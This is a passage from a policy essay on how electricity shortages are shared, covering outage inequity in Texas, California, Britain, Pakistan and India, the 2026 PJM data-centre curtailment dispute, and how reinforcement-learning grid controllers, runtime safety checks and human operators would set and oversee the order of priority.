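Studies may disagree about income partly because they measure outages differently. A household with a generator or a car can keep its phones charged during a blackout, so phone activity may make outages in richer areas look milder than they were. Satellite data may overstate outages, because a street also goes dark when its residents leave for a hotel. The racial gap is more consistent, at least statewide, but it shrinks when the model accounts for county. Some of the gap therefore exists because minority populations are larger in the south and east of Texas, where outages were concentrated.

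None of these studies had records of which circuits each utility switched off and why, so they can't distinguish deliberate cuts from lines that ice brought down. They are evidence of unequal results but not of intent. Oncor's chief executive told legislators that he had ordered his staff to spread the cuts evenly. He also said that the historically Black south of Dallas and the historically white north had fared about the same, but Oncor had no breakdown by ZIP code to support this.

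### Wildfire shutoffs in California

Californian utilities switch off power lines in dry, windy weather so that the lines can't start fires, even when the grid has plenty of power. The rule depends on forecast wind, humidity and the condition of vegetation near each line, so the people who lose supply are mostly those who live in fire-prone areas or get their power through them.

In October 2019, the utility PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses in a single shutoff. The fire danger was not in Humboldt County, on the damp north coast, but the county lost power because the transmission lines that supply it ran through the affected area. The California Public Utilities Commission examined three shutoffs from that autumn, using the company's reports and customer records. It found that PG&E had given no advance warning to about 50,000 customers, including some 1,100 in a programme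 for people who depend on electrical medical equipment. In 2021 the commission imposed a penalty of about $106 million.

A fair test would compare customers who faced the same fire risk but were on different lines. Comparing incomes alone would mislead, since fire-prone areas include both expensive hillside suburbs and poor rural towns. The clearest failure was that being on PG&E's register of medically vulnerable customers didn't guarantee a warning, let alone continued supply.

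### Britain, 9 August 2019

Britain's relays work like those in Texas, with the first stage set at 48.8 Hz. Just before 5 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Within moments, the Hornsea offshore wind farm and the Little Barford gas power station both lost output, and many small generators disconnected. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and the relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, roughly 5% of demand. Local operators restored power to everyone within about 45 minutes.

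The relays could not distinguish essential sites from others, and one of the circuits they opened supplied Newcastle Airport. The worst disruption came from a software setting on about 60 commuter trains, which shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz. Around half of them had to wait for a technician, and passengers were stranded for hours on lines that still had power.

Ofgem and a government committee investigated the event using records from the companies involved. The owners of the two large generators each agreed to pay £4.5 million, and UK Power Networks paid £1.5 million because it had begun reconnecting customers without clearance from the national operator. Ofgem and the committee both called for a review of which sites the relays cut off. They also found that some of the disconnected circuits contained solar panels and other small generators, so disconnecting them relieved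 the grid by less than planned. They focused on companies and essential services, and did not compare the incomes of the households that lost supply.

This resulted more from missing information than from bias. The engineers had set each relay according to how much load it would shed, but they did not know everything that was on the circuit by 2019.

### Paying for the neighbours in Pakistan

Several Pakistani utilities openly ration power according to how much money each feeder loses. A feeder is a circuit that may supply thousands of customers. The usual measure combines electricity that the utility never bills, because of theft or losses in the wires, with bills that customers never pay:

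loss = 1 − (share of electricity billed × share of bills collected)

If a utility bills for 80% of the power it sends down a feeder and collects 75% of the amount billed, the loss is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40%. Feeders with low losses get a nearly continuous supply, while those with the highest losses can be off for ten hours a day or more. A household that has paid every bill loses power for the same hours as a neighbour with an illegal connection, because the utility can only switch off the whole feeder.

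The national regulator, NEPRA, has found that the practice breaches its performance standards and has fined utilities for it. It objects that the rule punishes paying customers for what others do. It has also urged utilities to make cuts at individual neighbourhood transformers, so that fewer paying customers lose power, though some still would. The utilities respond that they can't keep buying electricity that nobody pays for. Pakistan has had more generating capacity than it needs in recent years, so these cuts often reflect a shortage of money rather than capacity.

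The utilities' billing data leave little doubt about the rule, but its effect on poor households is harder to isolate. High losses are common in poor districts, where bills take up more of a family's income, and in places where the police do little about theft. Poor maintenance also raises losses, so customers may be penalised for the utility's failings as well as their neighbours'.

### Elections and electricity in India

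Satellite images suggest that politicians in India direct more electricity to marginal constituencies, though no published rule tells them to. *Power and the Vote* (2015), by the political scientist Brian Min, combines night-time images with electoral records for almost 100,000 villages in the state of Uttar Pradesh. Min found that political representation affected which villages had light, including in areas that elected a party with its base among lower castes.

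Such evidence is hard to interpret because politicians may win in places that were already getting richer and brighter. *Election Cycles and Electricity Provision* (Baskaran, Min and Uppal, 2015) addresses this by studying by-elections, most of which were held because a sitting legislator had died. Neither the government nor the local economy determines the timing of a death. The study found that constituencies became brighter around these elections, with larger increases in closely contested seats and where the ruling party had a slim majority. It found no sign of lasting economic benefits.

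Campaign events and private spending could also add light, and satellite images don't show whether extra light comes from new lamps or longer hours of supply. Political influence over the supply is still the more likely explanation because of the pattern in contested seats.

### Solar owners and the capacity of the local grid

The example of the two houses on one cable implies that the house at the far end would lose more of its solar output. Hall and colleagues cite curtailment of about 8% of potential solar output in Texas in 2018 and in California in early 2020, but system-wide averages like these can't confirm the prediction because they don't show which owners lost output.

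The *Curtailment and Network Voltage Analysis Study* (UNSW Sydney, 2021) examined records from about 1,000 homes in Adelaide, South Australia, whose inverters cut back automatically when the local voltage was too high. On average, a home lost less than 1% of its solar output, but the worst-affected lost around a fifth. A home's position on the cable is only one possible reason for the difference. The voltage at the nearest transformer and the settings of each inverter also matter, and the voltage in some neighbourhoods was already high before any solar panels were exporting.

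A weak local grid can also prevent a household from installing solar panels. *Inequitable Access to Distributed Energy Resources due to Grid Infrastructure Limits in California* (Brockway, Conde and Callaway, 2021) combined census data with maps from the state's two largest private utilities showing how much extra solar power each circuit could accept. If every household served by those utilities had tried to install panels, the grid could have accommodated fewer than half of them. Circuits had less spare capacity per household in areas with a larger Black population and in areas that the state classes as disadvantaged, a category that covers pollution as well as poverty. Engineers may have built smaller circuits where people used less electricity, which would explain the gap without any intent to discriminate, but those households would still have less access.

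Where grid capacity is short, the usual rule for new connections is first come, first served. In early 2025, about 10,000 large users and 7,500 generation projects were waiting for a connection in the Netherlands, according to de Winkel and colleagues. The rule favours those who had the money and information to apply early, even though it looks neutral.

### What a learned controller would inherit

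There is clear evidence of intent only in Pakistan, where the utilities state their rule, and to a lesser extent in India. In Texas, the exemptions and the wiring explain much of what happened, but not all of the racial gap. Missing data made matters worse in Texas, Britain and California.

The wiring would also limit a reinforcement learning controller, which could switch off only whole circuits. More switches would help any operator, whether or not it used learning. Austin Energy has installed devices that can split a circuit of 100 homes into two groups of 50 (KUT, 2021). Smart meters could in principle cut off individual homes, but an expert told Skibell and Lee that in 2021 the systems behind them in Texas could handle only a couple of thousand requests a day. Austin's outages peaked at about 4,000 customers in a January 2026 storm, compared with 220,000 in 2021 (Reporting Texas, 2026).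 Those totals include storm damage as well as ordered cuts, so they don't show that rotating outages would now work.

The controller could improve on the rota by tracking how long each circuit has been off. In the example where 55% of circuits were available to be cut off and half of those had to be off at any time, an even rotation over three days would leave each of them without power for about 37 hours. Without rotation, some would be off for all 72 hours and others would never be cut off. The exempt circuits would still keep their power throughout. Reconnection also limits rotation, because a cold neighbourhood draws far more power than usual when all its heaters start at once.

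An incomplete list of critical sites is more dangerous, because a trained policy would treat an unlisted gas plant like a warehouse. The controller could learn the plant's importance in training only if the simulator included the gas network and the controller gave enough weight to later losses. Suppose cutting off the plant reduces electricity generation six hours later, which is 72 five-minute steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the controller counts that loss at 48% of its size, but with 0.9 it counts only 0.05%. In Texas, neither the utilities nor ERCOT had the information to build such a simulator, and a controller can't safely learn the plant's importance by trial and error during a real blackout.

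Past records could also teach a controller to repeat old decisions. If designers trained it to imitate Indian operators, it could learn to favour contested seats without receiving electoral data, since location and date carry much of the same information. Deleting race from a Texan data set would fail for a similar reason. Demand forecasts could have the same effect less obviously, because meters record no consumption during an outage. A Pakistani feeder that is off for ten hours a day therefore appears to need less electricity than it does, and a controller that bases each district's share on that record would again give that feeder too little. If the reward also counted revenue, the controller would probably learn the loss-based rule by itself. Designers can correct the meter data fairly easily if someone has logged the outages.

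A regulator would also need such logs to compare a controller with the existing rules. After the Texas blackout, the utilities serving San Antonio and Houston declined to give Skibell and Lee figures by neighbourhood.

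## Who sets the order of priority

Most of the rules for who lost power in those cases have an identifiable source. British officials wrote the rota, Texas utilities kept the lists of critical sites, and Pakistani utilities adopted the loss formula that their regulator objects to. If a grid operator used a reinforcement learning (RL) controller instead, some of the priorities would be set in its specification, possibly by different people.

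### Three kinds of power

Chapman and colleagues describe this shift using three kinds of power distinguished by the political theorist Steven Lukes. The most visible kind is taking the decision, which means getting others to comply with a choice. Setting the agenda means controlling which choices come up for decision. Defining the situation, which they call "world-making" power, means shaping what people take for granted, so that they accept an outcome without thinking to question it. Each kind corresponds to part of a reinforcement learning (RL) system.

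| Kind of power | Part of the RL system | Example on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the decision | The reward function the designer picks, and the choice to put the trained policy to use | Valuing a megawatt-hour at $20,000 in district A and $4,000 in district C |
| Setting the agenda | The range of reward functions and simulated environments that anyone considers | Comparing several sets of dollar values, but never a limit on how long one district can be off |
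| Defining the situation | The states, the actions and the transitions between them | Describing each district only by its demand, with no record of earlier outages |

A city council could argue for months over whether C's figure should be $4,000 or $8,000 without noticing the missing record. The list of observations may affect C's residents more than the dollar values do, although the dollar values look like the political part of the design.

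Chapman and colleagues trace the problem to the origins of reinforcement learning (RL), which researchers developed mainly on games and simple physical tasks. The rules of chess fix the possible positions and moves, but no such rules settle what belongs in the description of a fishery, or of a district during a power cut.

The list of actions can be just as political. Chapman and colleagues discuss a controller that other researchers trained on a simplified model of the world's climate and economy. It could choose a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy or protection of nature, and its reward depended on how far the simulated world stayed from environmental limits. Unlike an ordinary climate projection, an RL controller needs a list of permitted policies, and companies that would pay the tax or collect the subsidy have a reason to influence it. A grid software vendor that also sells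 batteries has a similar reason to include battery charging in the list and omit payments to factories for pausing production.

### Do engineers end up making public policy?

Chapman and colleagues argue that relying on private companies' platforms takes the power to define problems away from elected decision-makers, even when they keep the final say. Applied to a power shortage, the argument has five premises.

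1. The physical limits of a grid usually leave several ways to share a shortage, so somebody has to choose who loses supply.
2. With a learned controller, the specification makes much of that choice.
3. The vendor's engineers write the specification.
4. The officials who approve the controller can't tell what they are choosing.
5. Choices about who bears a public burden belong to people who answer to the public for them.

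If all five hold, vendors and their engineers would be making public policy without a mandate.

A shortage leaves a choice about who gets electricity. The wiring limits the options, but within those limits the algorithm's specification strongly influences the order of priority. Gilbert and colleagues likewise say that specifying a reward often amounts to a public policy decision.

The contract determines whether the vendor writes the specification. A grid operator or regulator could write the reward function and hire a company only to train the controller. Engineers would probably still make some decisions, because training may not work unless they simplify the observations or the reward. The MARL2GRID-TR reward has no curtailment term, which harms nobody in a benchmark but on a working grid would affect how readily the controller cut people's solar and wind output.

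Democracies often delegate decisions to unelected experts. The US president appoints the members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and engineers choose relay settings. People generally accept this because an elected body defined the job and can take it back, so an engineer's lack of a popular mandate does not by itself make the arrangement illegitimate. Delegation becomes a problem when officials don't realise what they have handed over, because they are then unlikely to ask for it back.

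The argument therefore depends mostly on what officials can see. An obvious objection is that conventional grid software already contains political choices that few people notice. Nobody asked voters about dispatch software that assigns equal value to every customer's supply, or about relay standards that expose small utilities' customers to deeper cuts in the first round.

Chapman and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that the people who already hold power decide whose interests count, and that RL "only refracts these issues onto a new set of stakeholders". But they consider RL different in that people are less able to find out why a learned policy took an action or what it would have done in other circumstances. By contrast, anyone can read the Texas relay thresholds and ask why they are set where they are.

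This difference is real but easy to overstate. An engineer can run a trained policy through thousands of simulated shortages, count the hours each district loses, change one input and run it again. These tests can show who loses under the policy even though the neural network's weights remain unreadable. But outsiders need the policy and a good simulator to run them, and a vendor may treat both as trade secrets. The delegation argument is therefore strong against a closed commercial product and much weaker against a controller that a public body can test for itself. The argument is also still a forecast, since Chapman and colleagues base it on two proposed uses of RL that researchers have tested only in simulation.

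### When the regulator depends on the vendor's model

A specification can lead to regulatory capture without anyone lobbying the regulator. Suppose an operator buys a controller, and both the controller and the operator's official reports describe each district only by its demand. A few years later, the regulator wants to protect people who depend on home ventilators and asks what this would require. The operator passes the question to the vendor, which has the only simulator that reproduces the controller's behaviour. The simulator doesn't represent ventilators or any switch that controls an area smaller than a district, so the vendor truthfully replies that the rule would require a new model and another year of training. The regulator then settles for a change the existing model can represent, such as a slightly higher value for one district.

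Chapman and colleagues call for open-source requirements and public control of data, which would let the regulator check the vendor's answer. They note that training can take more computing time than most bodies can afford, so opening the code may not be enough. They also want affected communities to take part through interviews, surveys, discussion groups and mapping exercises while designers are still defining the problem. This seems most useful for finding out what the model has left out, because residents know things like who on their street has a ventilator. They can't reasonably be expected to check a discount factor.

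### What a written reward brings into the open

The opposing argument is that a reward function makes people state priorities they could previously leave unstated. In Austin in 2021, nobody had to declare that parts of the east side should lose more power than downtown. If a designer had been required to enter a value for each district, the council could have asked why one was lower than another.

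Gilbert and colleagues see a political opportunity here as well as a risk. They think RL could help people choose how a service works, who receives it and under what conditions. A city could then decide, for example, that the gains from a more efficient grid should go to poorer residents. They also say designers need policymakers' help to set goals and constraints. They would like the designer's job to become more like a civil engineer's, with public authorities certifying the people who do it.

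Writing a value down helps only if people can connect it to a result and compare that result with an alternative. A line of code that sets C's value to 4,000 gives a council much less to debate than a statement such as "C loses six hours and A loses none, and giving each district two hours off would cost $400,000 more".

Expressing a judgement as a number can also make it look like a measurement. Economists often estimate the value of lost load by asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage. A poor household may give a low figure because it has little money, even if the outage would do it serious harm. Once that figure is in the reward, the controller cuts poor districts first, and the operator can describe the result as minimising losses.

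The order of priority can depend heavily on what the estimate of losses includes. A data centre without backup generators might lose a large sum in an hour without grid power, while an otherwise identical one with generators might lose very little. A controller that minimised total loss would cut power to the second long before the first, so a company could protect its supply by not buying generators. A legislator who wanted homes to have priority over data centres would probably not have intended that.

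Even a clear instruction can change when an engineer turns it into weights. Suppose a state orders that data centres lose power before homes, and the designer values a megawatt-hour at $9,000 for data centres and $10,000 for homes. A line then overloads near a town. The controller can fix this by cutting 10 megawatts to homes in the town or 15 megawatts to a data centre further away. An hour of the first costs $100,000 and an hour of the second costs $135,000, so the controller cuts power to the homes. To follow the state's order in this case, the designer would have to value a megawatt-hour for homes at more than $13,500. The state didn't specify how many megawatts of data-centre load to cut to spare one megawatt of homes, so the designer has to decide.

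### The dispute over data centres in PJM

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, D.C. In 2026 it tried to establish that new data centres should lose power before other customers. The dispute shows how hard it can be to find anyone with the authority to set such an order of priority, although no learned controller was involved.

PJM holds auctions in which power stations commit to being available in later years. In *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path*, Conboy (2026) wrote as chair of PJM's board that two auctions in a row had fallen well short of the amount needed for reliable supply. PJM expected about 70 gigawatts of new demand from very large customers by 2038, and about 15 gigawatts of generating capacity had closed since 2022. The July 2026 auction ended 6,831 megawatts short, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's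 Reliability Backstop Auction*.

One possible response was to refuse new connections. PJM's independent market monitor had already complained to FERC about large loads connecting when the grid couldn't serve them reliably, but RTO Insider reported that FERC found the monitor had not proved its case.

PJM changed its own position several times. In January 2026, its board adopted "connect and manage" (PJM, 2026). A large new customer could connect without bringing its own power supply, but in a severe shortage it would have to cut its use before PJM called on emergency demand response, in which customers agree to use less. By June, PJM had scaled this back to an optional register of large customers for states to use.

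The state regulators' association, OPSI (2026), objected to this retreat. It wanted PJM to decide how much each area had to cut and the states to decide which customers would lose supply. It warned that as many as 14 sets of rules could result, and that data centres might build wherever they were least likely to be cut off. The regulators of West Virginia and Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, abstained. In a non-binding vote, PJM's members rejected all 11 versions of the curtailment plan put to them, according to Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy business group.

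The board went ahead with a compulsory scheme, which PJM filed with FERC on 13 August. It applied to new sites of at least 50 megawatts that had not secured enough new supply by June 2027. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explains that only the part of a site's demand not covered by new supply could be cut early. A data centre that needed 200 megawatts and had paid for 120 megawatts of new capacity could therefore have had the other 80 megawatts cut early.

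In an emergency, PJM would have divided the cut among areas in proportion to their uncovered load, according to the American Public Power Association. If two areas with 3,000 and 1,000 megawatts of uncovered load had shared a 1,000-megawatt cut, the first would have given up 750 megawatts and the second 250. Under PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), states and utilities would then have identified the sites to curtail. PJM could not do this itself because it has no authority to curtail individual sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*.

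Consumer advocates mostly liked the idea. In WVTF's *The Mid-Atlantic's electric grid operator is taking steps* (2026), Claire Lang-Ree of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called PJM's plans good news for consumers, though the benefits to household bills would depend on what states did next. The PJM Legislators' Collaborative (2026), a group of state lawmakers, feared that the board's decision would still not protect their constituents from high prices and unreliable supply.

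The data-centre industry complained that the scheme was discriminatory. If two identical data centres stood side by side, one already running when the scheme started and the other new, both would put the same strain on the same lines in a shortage, but only the new one would have to cut its use. Conboy defends this difference in the letter, arguing that large newcomers without their own supply should not make service less reliable for existing customers. OPSI similarly argued that existing homes and businesses had not meaningfully contributed to the recent shortfalls. A data-centre company could answer that every customer's demand adds to a shortage, and that old factories are not asked to bring their own power supply. The disagreement is about whether arriving late is a good reason to be cut first, which measurements of the grid cannot settle.

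FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October but left the register intact. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC found the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory. PJM had left the choice of individual sites to states and utilities, but this did not satisfy FERC. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, FERC objected especially to PJM telling states and utilities which customers to cut off and how to set rates. Deciding that a whole class of customers is cut off first already sets much of the order of priority.

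FERC commissioner David Rosner agreed with much of what PJM wanted. He said that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators had to set "clear rules for which customers should be curtailed first". He also wanted these cuts to come only after voluntary demand response had run out, whereas PJM wanted to make them before calling on the customers it pays to use less.

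PJM returned to FERC on 16 November with a plan for faster connections. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, the plan includes firm and non-firm service, which PJM wants to start on 16 March 2027. Customers who take non-firm service agree in advance that the operator may interrupt it. Their agreement avoids part of the discrimination problem, but it doesn't settle who goes first among customers who choose firm service.

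The other five regional operators that FERC ordered to justify or change their rules for large customers have also filed plans. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (1 December 2026) reports that the regions' tools are similar but their approaches to curtailment differ, and that retail service is still a matter for the states.

### What a designer could do without an order

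An engineer writing a reward function for the PJM region in December 2026 would have no agreed regional rule on data centres to put in it. If every customer had the same value, disconnections would depend on location, and some homes would lose power before data centres. Giving data centres a lower value would write into the software a priority that FERC has just told PJM it can't impose. Training the controller on past emergencies would make past practice the rule. The engineer couldn't leave the question open, because the controller has to disconnect somebody. Any of these options would give the controller an order of priority, but it wouldn't be legitimate until someone with the authority to set it had done so.

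Official authority doesn't guarantee a fair order of priority. The 1928 plan that segregated Austin, for example, was an official city plan. But when a public body sets the order, people at least know whose decision to challenge.

In the meantime, the controller could calculate only how much load each area has to shed to keep the grid stable, and the utilities could use their existing lists to choose which customers to cut off. This is close to the division of work OPSI asked for, and it needs no new ranking of customers.

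Separate state rules would not be enough for a controller that chose customers across the whole region. Suppose one state values a data centre's lost supply at $2,000 per megawatt-hour and its neighbour values it at $9,000. A controller that minimises total losses across both states would cut all of the first state's data centres before any of the neighbour's, even if the neighbour's had caused the shortage. The first state would then have a reason to raise its figure, as district C's program did when it reported $9,000. The states, or a body with authority over all of them, would first have to decide how much of a shortage each state should bear.

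## Fixed limits and human operators

Even a controller with an agreed order of priority can sometimes propose a harmful action. A runtime check can block the action, or an operator in the control room can refuse to approve it. How well the check works depends on the limits written into it, and the operator needs enough time and information to disagree.

### Testing an action before it happens

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Gitesh Malik puts a runtime check between a learned policy and a simulated grid.

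1. The policy proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line.
2. A fast simulation predicts the loading of every line one step later.
3. If no line would exceed 98% of its limit, the controller carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, the check blocks the action and substitutes another.

Malik's general method substitutes the safe action that differs least from the proposal. In the tested version, the check left the grid as it was.

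For the stress tests, Malik disconnected a line on a 14-substation grid and ran each controller for up to 200 steps, or about 17 hours. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL policy | 50 | 121% | None |
| Ordinary RL policy with check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

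The check roughly tripled how long the ordinary policy survived, but lines still went well over their limits. Blocking a bad action doesn't repair an overload that a fault has already caused, and doing nothing may be unsafe too. The two-level controller, whose policy picks broad switching goals for a lower layer to carry out, hardly needed the check. This test didn't include that controller without a check, so it can't show how much the check contributed.

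Malik then tested the controllers on a 118-substation grid without retraining them, and all of them lasted the full 200 steps. The highest loading was 98% for the two-level controller alone and 87% with the check, which blocked about 12 actions per run. But the ordinary policy reached only 88% without the check, which weakens Malik's conclusion that such policies are insufficient for grid control. The policies could only disconnect a line or do nothing, so the tests provide no evidence about load shedding.

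A check that predicts only one step ahead can approve an action that overloads a line an hour later. Malik suggests longer predictions, but these would still depend on an accurate model of the grid. In South Australia in 2016, a check whose model left out the wind turbines' protection setting would have approved plans that relied on those turbines.

### Google's cooling system

Google used runtime checks on real equipment in its data centres. In 2016 it introduced a program that recommended cooling settings, which staff reviewed and applied by hand. They found this took too much effort and asked whether the program could make the changes itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system.

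Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The program discarded actions with low confidence ratings and compared the rest with safety limits that the data centre's staff had written. It then sent its instructions to the building's local control system, which checked them against its own limits. An error in the remote software therefore couldn't push the cooling outside the local limits unless the local check failed too. Staff could also switch the AI off at any time, and the building's ordinary rules would take over.

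Energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months, although Google had confined the system to a narrow range of settings. Google planned to widen that range as the technology matured, but has published little about whether it did.

A data centre is an easier case than a grid short of power. One company owned the equipment and bore the consequences, and the ordinary rules could keep the servers cool without the AI. In a power shortage, no fallback keeps everyone supplied, so whoever writes the fallback also decides who loses power.

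### Adding a limit on burden

Limits on voltage and line loading do not protect district C from repeated outages. In the three-district example, one district has to be off in each of six hours, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences, and supply matches demand in all of them. If the network can run safely with any one district off, a check on voltages and line loads passes all 729, including the one that leaves C without power for all six hours.

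Someone therefore has to add an explicit limit on burden, such as a maximum number of hours without power per district. The table shows the effect when the values of lost load stay constant.

| Most hours off per district | Sequences that pass | Cheapest plan that passes | Cost of lost supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 729 | C off for 6 hours | $240,000 |
| 4 | 690 | C off for 4, B for 2 | $320,000 |
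| 3 | 510 | B and C off for 3 each | $360,000 |
| 2 | 90 | Each off for 2 | $640,000 |

Unlike a penalty in the reward function, a fixed limit applies every time, not just on average. It is also easier for a council to debate than a dollar value.

To close the loopholes described earlier, the check needs its own record of how many minutes each district has been off, and that record must not reset at midnight.

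A strict limit can become impossible to meet. If each of the three districts can lose power for at most two hours, together they can cover a six-hour shortage. If the shortage lasts a seventh hour, the check will reject every option. Leaving the grid alone, as Malik's check did, would let the frequency fall until the relays cut power to whichever circuits they control. A better fallback would be a written rule for exceeding the limit, such as cutting power to the district that has lost the fewest hours. The rule also needs a way to break the tie if all three are equal.

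### How much time a person has

Strict human approval means that the system acts only after a person agrees. With a veto, it acts unless someone stops it. If events move too fast for either, people can only set the rules beforehand and review the results afterwards.

| Time available | Example | What a person can realistically do |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds or less | Relays shed load as frequency falls | Approve the settings in advance and review the event later |
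| Minutes | A line overloads after an equipment failure | Choose from a short list of tested actions, or veto one |
| Hours | Congestion builds up during the day | Run further simulations, call power stations, then approve |
| A day ahead | Staff plan tomorrow's switching or rota | Compare alternatives and send a plan back for changes |

Fuxjäger and colleagues say control-room operators have between a few minutes and several hours to deal with congestion. Their prototype assistant searches for solutions in under three seconds, which leaves the operator almost all of that time. It ranks possible actions and shows whether the grid could withstand another failure after each one. The operator can test an action in a simulation before confirming it.

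Frequent decisions are hard for people to review even when none is urgent. A controller that adjusts car chargers every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day for each transformer. Nobody could examine all of those across a city, so people would have to approve the limits and leave the individual actions to the program.

The controller could alert an operator only when its confidence is low, as RTE's 2021 contest required. But *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best controllers failed in more than 30% of the contest scenarios and that their alarms were no more reliable. An operator who waits for such an alarm may therefore get no warning.

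### What control-room assistants show

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a program at the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. GridOptions proposes ways to relieve congestion by switching, and its first version covered nine substations in one part of the country. It searches for good plans with conventional optimisation methods rather than reinforcement learning.

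*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a tool that control-room operators consult in the evening, when they can wait about an hour for an answer. A table shows each switching plan's highest line loading for every hour of the next day, both with all equipment working and after any single failure, and how many substations staff would have to switch. Yellow and red mark the hours when a line would pass a warning threshold. Simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%.

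The tool could produce 20 to 30 plans for each day, but staff would have had to understand a new set every evening. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist, to be updated perhaps once a month after discussion with them. This makes informed approval more realistic, but it also gives whoever compiles the shortlist the agenda-setting power described earlier. That probably matters little for switching plans. But if every plan on a load-shedding shortlist began by cutting off district C, the person approving one would have no real say over who lost power.

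GridOptions presents evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say this reduces both excessive trust and excessive distrust. The idea is plausible, but it needs testing with deliberately bad plans.

Koster (2025) watched eight TenneT control-room operators across two half-shifts for the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*. In one incident, the loading of a line rose to 110%, although the forecast had shown no problem. When it reached 120%, the operator simulated two switching plans and found that neither would solve it. Staff regularly compared one program's output with another's, partly because they would be responsible for the decision. Under pressure, though, they sometimes had time to watch only the bar charts of line loading. An assistant would probably be useless at such moments if operators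 had to open another menu to see the hours each district had lost.

AI still plays a small part in these decisions. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), staff at both transmission operators it studied still choose switching plans from experience. At an industry conference in September 2026, Jendrian (2026) presented a reinforcement learning assistant for overloads after a fault, but only as a demonstration. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) lists obstacles to using AI in US control rooms, including confidential grid data that developers can't use for training and extreme events that the AI has never encountered.

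### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice even when other information contradicts it. Researchers don't appear to have measured how often grid control-room staff accept wrong advice, so the evidence comes from other work. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), a set of experiments on industrial control rooms, found that an AI assistant reduced participants' perceived workload and improved their situational awareness. Neither result shows that people would notice when the assistant was wrong.

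*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

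Professional pilots may be open to the same influence. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose where to divert a flight in a scenario where Hanover airport was running out of capacity. One of the eight pilots without AI support chose Hanover, compared with three to six of the eight in each group with AI support. With groups this small, chance could explain much of the difference.

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports an experiment in which participants agreed with 71% of an aid's wrong recommendations. The aid was right 87% of the time, so following it was usually sensible. Some participants may also have made the same mistakes without the aid.

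Other studies found less over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Many participants in the other studies were online workers with little reason to check the advice. Control-room staff have a strong reason to check, but expertise alone is not a dependable safeguard, since the radiologists were also experts at a familiar task.

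Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. In the hostile-intentions experiment, they raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but had no effect on how often people followed wrong advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested a navigation aid for ships. When participants knew that the aid had considered the collision rules, they followed 72% of its recommendations, compared with 66% in an earlier experiment. This made them safer because the aid was usually right, but greater compliance would do harm whenever it was wrong.

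According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the advice is easier than solving the problem alone. Designers of grid assistants could therefore aim for explanations that staff can check quickly. A list of the inputs that most influenced a neural network would be hard to check in a hurry. A line on the screen showing that C has been off for four hours today and A has not been off at all would take seconds to read, and staff could compare it with the switching log.

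Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, members of the public judged whether defendants were guilty, and wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgment. Deciding first takes time, so a control-room operator could sketch a plan before opening GridOptions in the evening, but not while a line is minutes from tripping.

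### When the operator takes the blame

A person whose approval changes little can still end up responsible for the outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in an important tank, so operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error. The presidential commission identified systemic problems, but also wrote that the accident would have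 been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects that they were blamed while the control-room designers, and the managers who had ignored recurring faults, received less attention.

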